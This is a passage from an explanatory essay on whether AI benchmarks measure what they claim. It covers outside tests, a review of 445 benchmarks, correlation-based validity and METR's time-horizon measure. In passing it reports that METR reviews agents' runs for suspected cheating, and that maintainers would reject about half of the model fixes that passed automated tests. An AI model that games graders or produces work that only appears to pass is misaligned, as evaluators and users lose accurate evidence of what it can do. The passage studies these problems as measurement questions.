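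The objection from Texas would still apply, because the outside test might cover skills that the benchmark was never meant to measure. A third test could help if it used new items in the benchmark's own format, as GSM1k did for GSM8K. If the newer model did well on the new items but not on the outside test, it would probably have learned the type of task more than the wider skill.

Leaving out items can distort this comparison, just as leaving out pupils did in Kentucky. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified problems for two of its models because of technical difficulties. A model that solved 70% of the 477 would score 66.8% on the full set if it failed the other 23.

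The outside test would lose its value if it became a popular target. *Educational Measurement Fifth Edition Chapter 16* (2026), citing work by Koretz and Hamilton, says that evidence that a test is valid when little depends on it isn't enough to justify using it to hold schools to account. Similarly, a benchmark that predicted useful work before developers trained for it needs to be checked again afterwards.

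### A review of 445 benchmarks

Most benchmark designers don't offer much evidence that their tests measure what they claim. For *Measuring what Matters*, 29 expert reviewers examined 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. They judged nearly every benchmark to have a weakness in at least one area. The review makes eight recommendations to designers:

1. Define the ability. Of the benchmarks reviewed, 78.2% gave a definition, but nearly half of these definitions were contested.
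2. Measure only that ability. About a fifth of benchmarks required a particular output format, which a model can get wrong even when it knows the answer.
3. Choose representative items. Only 17.1% used random sampling for any of their items, and fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks.
4. Explain the limits of any reused material. More than a third of benchmarks took items from earlier benchmarks or human exams.
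5. Check for contamination and hold some items back.
6. Use statistics to compare models. Only 16.0% reported uncertainty or ran statistical tests.
7. Study the errors that models make, to see whether they come from a lack of the intended ability.
8. Justify the claim that the test is valid. Only 53.4% offered any evidence.

The reviewers applied these recommendations to GSM8K, the school arithmetic benchmark. They consider it generally valid as a test of solving school mathematics problems, although contamination has probably raised its scores. They consider the scores less valid as a measure of logical reasoning, because the problems also require reading comprehension and arithmetic.

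The percentages are approximate, because two people reviewing the same paper agreed only moderately. The review also left out tests that companies published outside conferences, including some of the best known.

Designers can also use correlations between tests as evidence of validity. Kearns describes two requirements from measurement theory. Scores on tests of the same ability should correlate with one another (convergent validity), and they should correlate less with scores on tests of other abilities (discriminant validity). Epoch AI found that AI benchmark scores correlate almost as much between categories as within them, so current benchmarks show better convergent than discriminant validity. A high score on a mathematics benchmark may therefore reflect a model's general capability as much as its skill in mathematics.

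### Can a manager rely on METR's time horizon?

If a manager at a software company reads that a model has a 50% time horizon of two hours, she may wonder whether it could complete half of her team's two-hour tasks. METR's suite meets some conditions for answering her question better than it meets others.

| Condition | What METR does | How well it suits her question |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks drawn from the work | Uses self-contained tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity | Poorly, because none come from her team |
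| Unseen tasks | Keeps some tasks private and requires hosts of open models not to retain them | Fairly well |
| Sound grader | Grades automatically, with people reviewing suspected cheating | Well for finding cheating, less well for judging quality |
| Realistic harness | Chooses and adjusts a harness for each model on a separate small set of tasks | Well if her team uses something similar |
| Suitable reliability | Reports 50% and 80% horizons, but treats values above 16 hours as unreliable | Well, unless she needs near-certainty |
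| Outside check | Compares automatic grading with human judgement in separate studies | Well, and the results suggest caution |

Several of these weaknesses would make the figure too optimistic for her. Real tasks are often less clearly defined than METR's, and METR found that agents did worse on messier ones. Performance also fell substantially when people judged the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests. In METR's study of SWE-bench Verified, maintainers would have rejected about half of the models' fixes that passed the tests.

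METR timed skilled contractors who were new to the project, so an employee who knows the code may finish its two-hour tasks faster. A task that takes her own staff two hours could therefore be well beyond the model's two-hour horizon. The model would probably complete fewer than half of those tasks, unless her team's work suits it unusually well.

METR's figures are more useful for comparing models on similar software tasks or following progress over several years. METR runs each model six times on every task, which helps separate consistent failures from occasional ones. Six attempts at one task are still much less informative than one attempt at each of six different tasks.

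The manager could get a better answer from 50 of her team's own recent two-hour tasks, chosen at random. For each one, she would restore the code to its state before the task was done, remove any record of the later solution, and let the model work with the tools her team uses. Colleagues would decide whether to accept the result without knowing whether a person or a model had written it. If the true success rate were 50%, her estimate would have a standard deviation of about seven percentage points, which is precise enough to tell a model that can do half of the tasks from one that can do a fifth.
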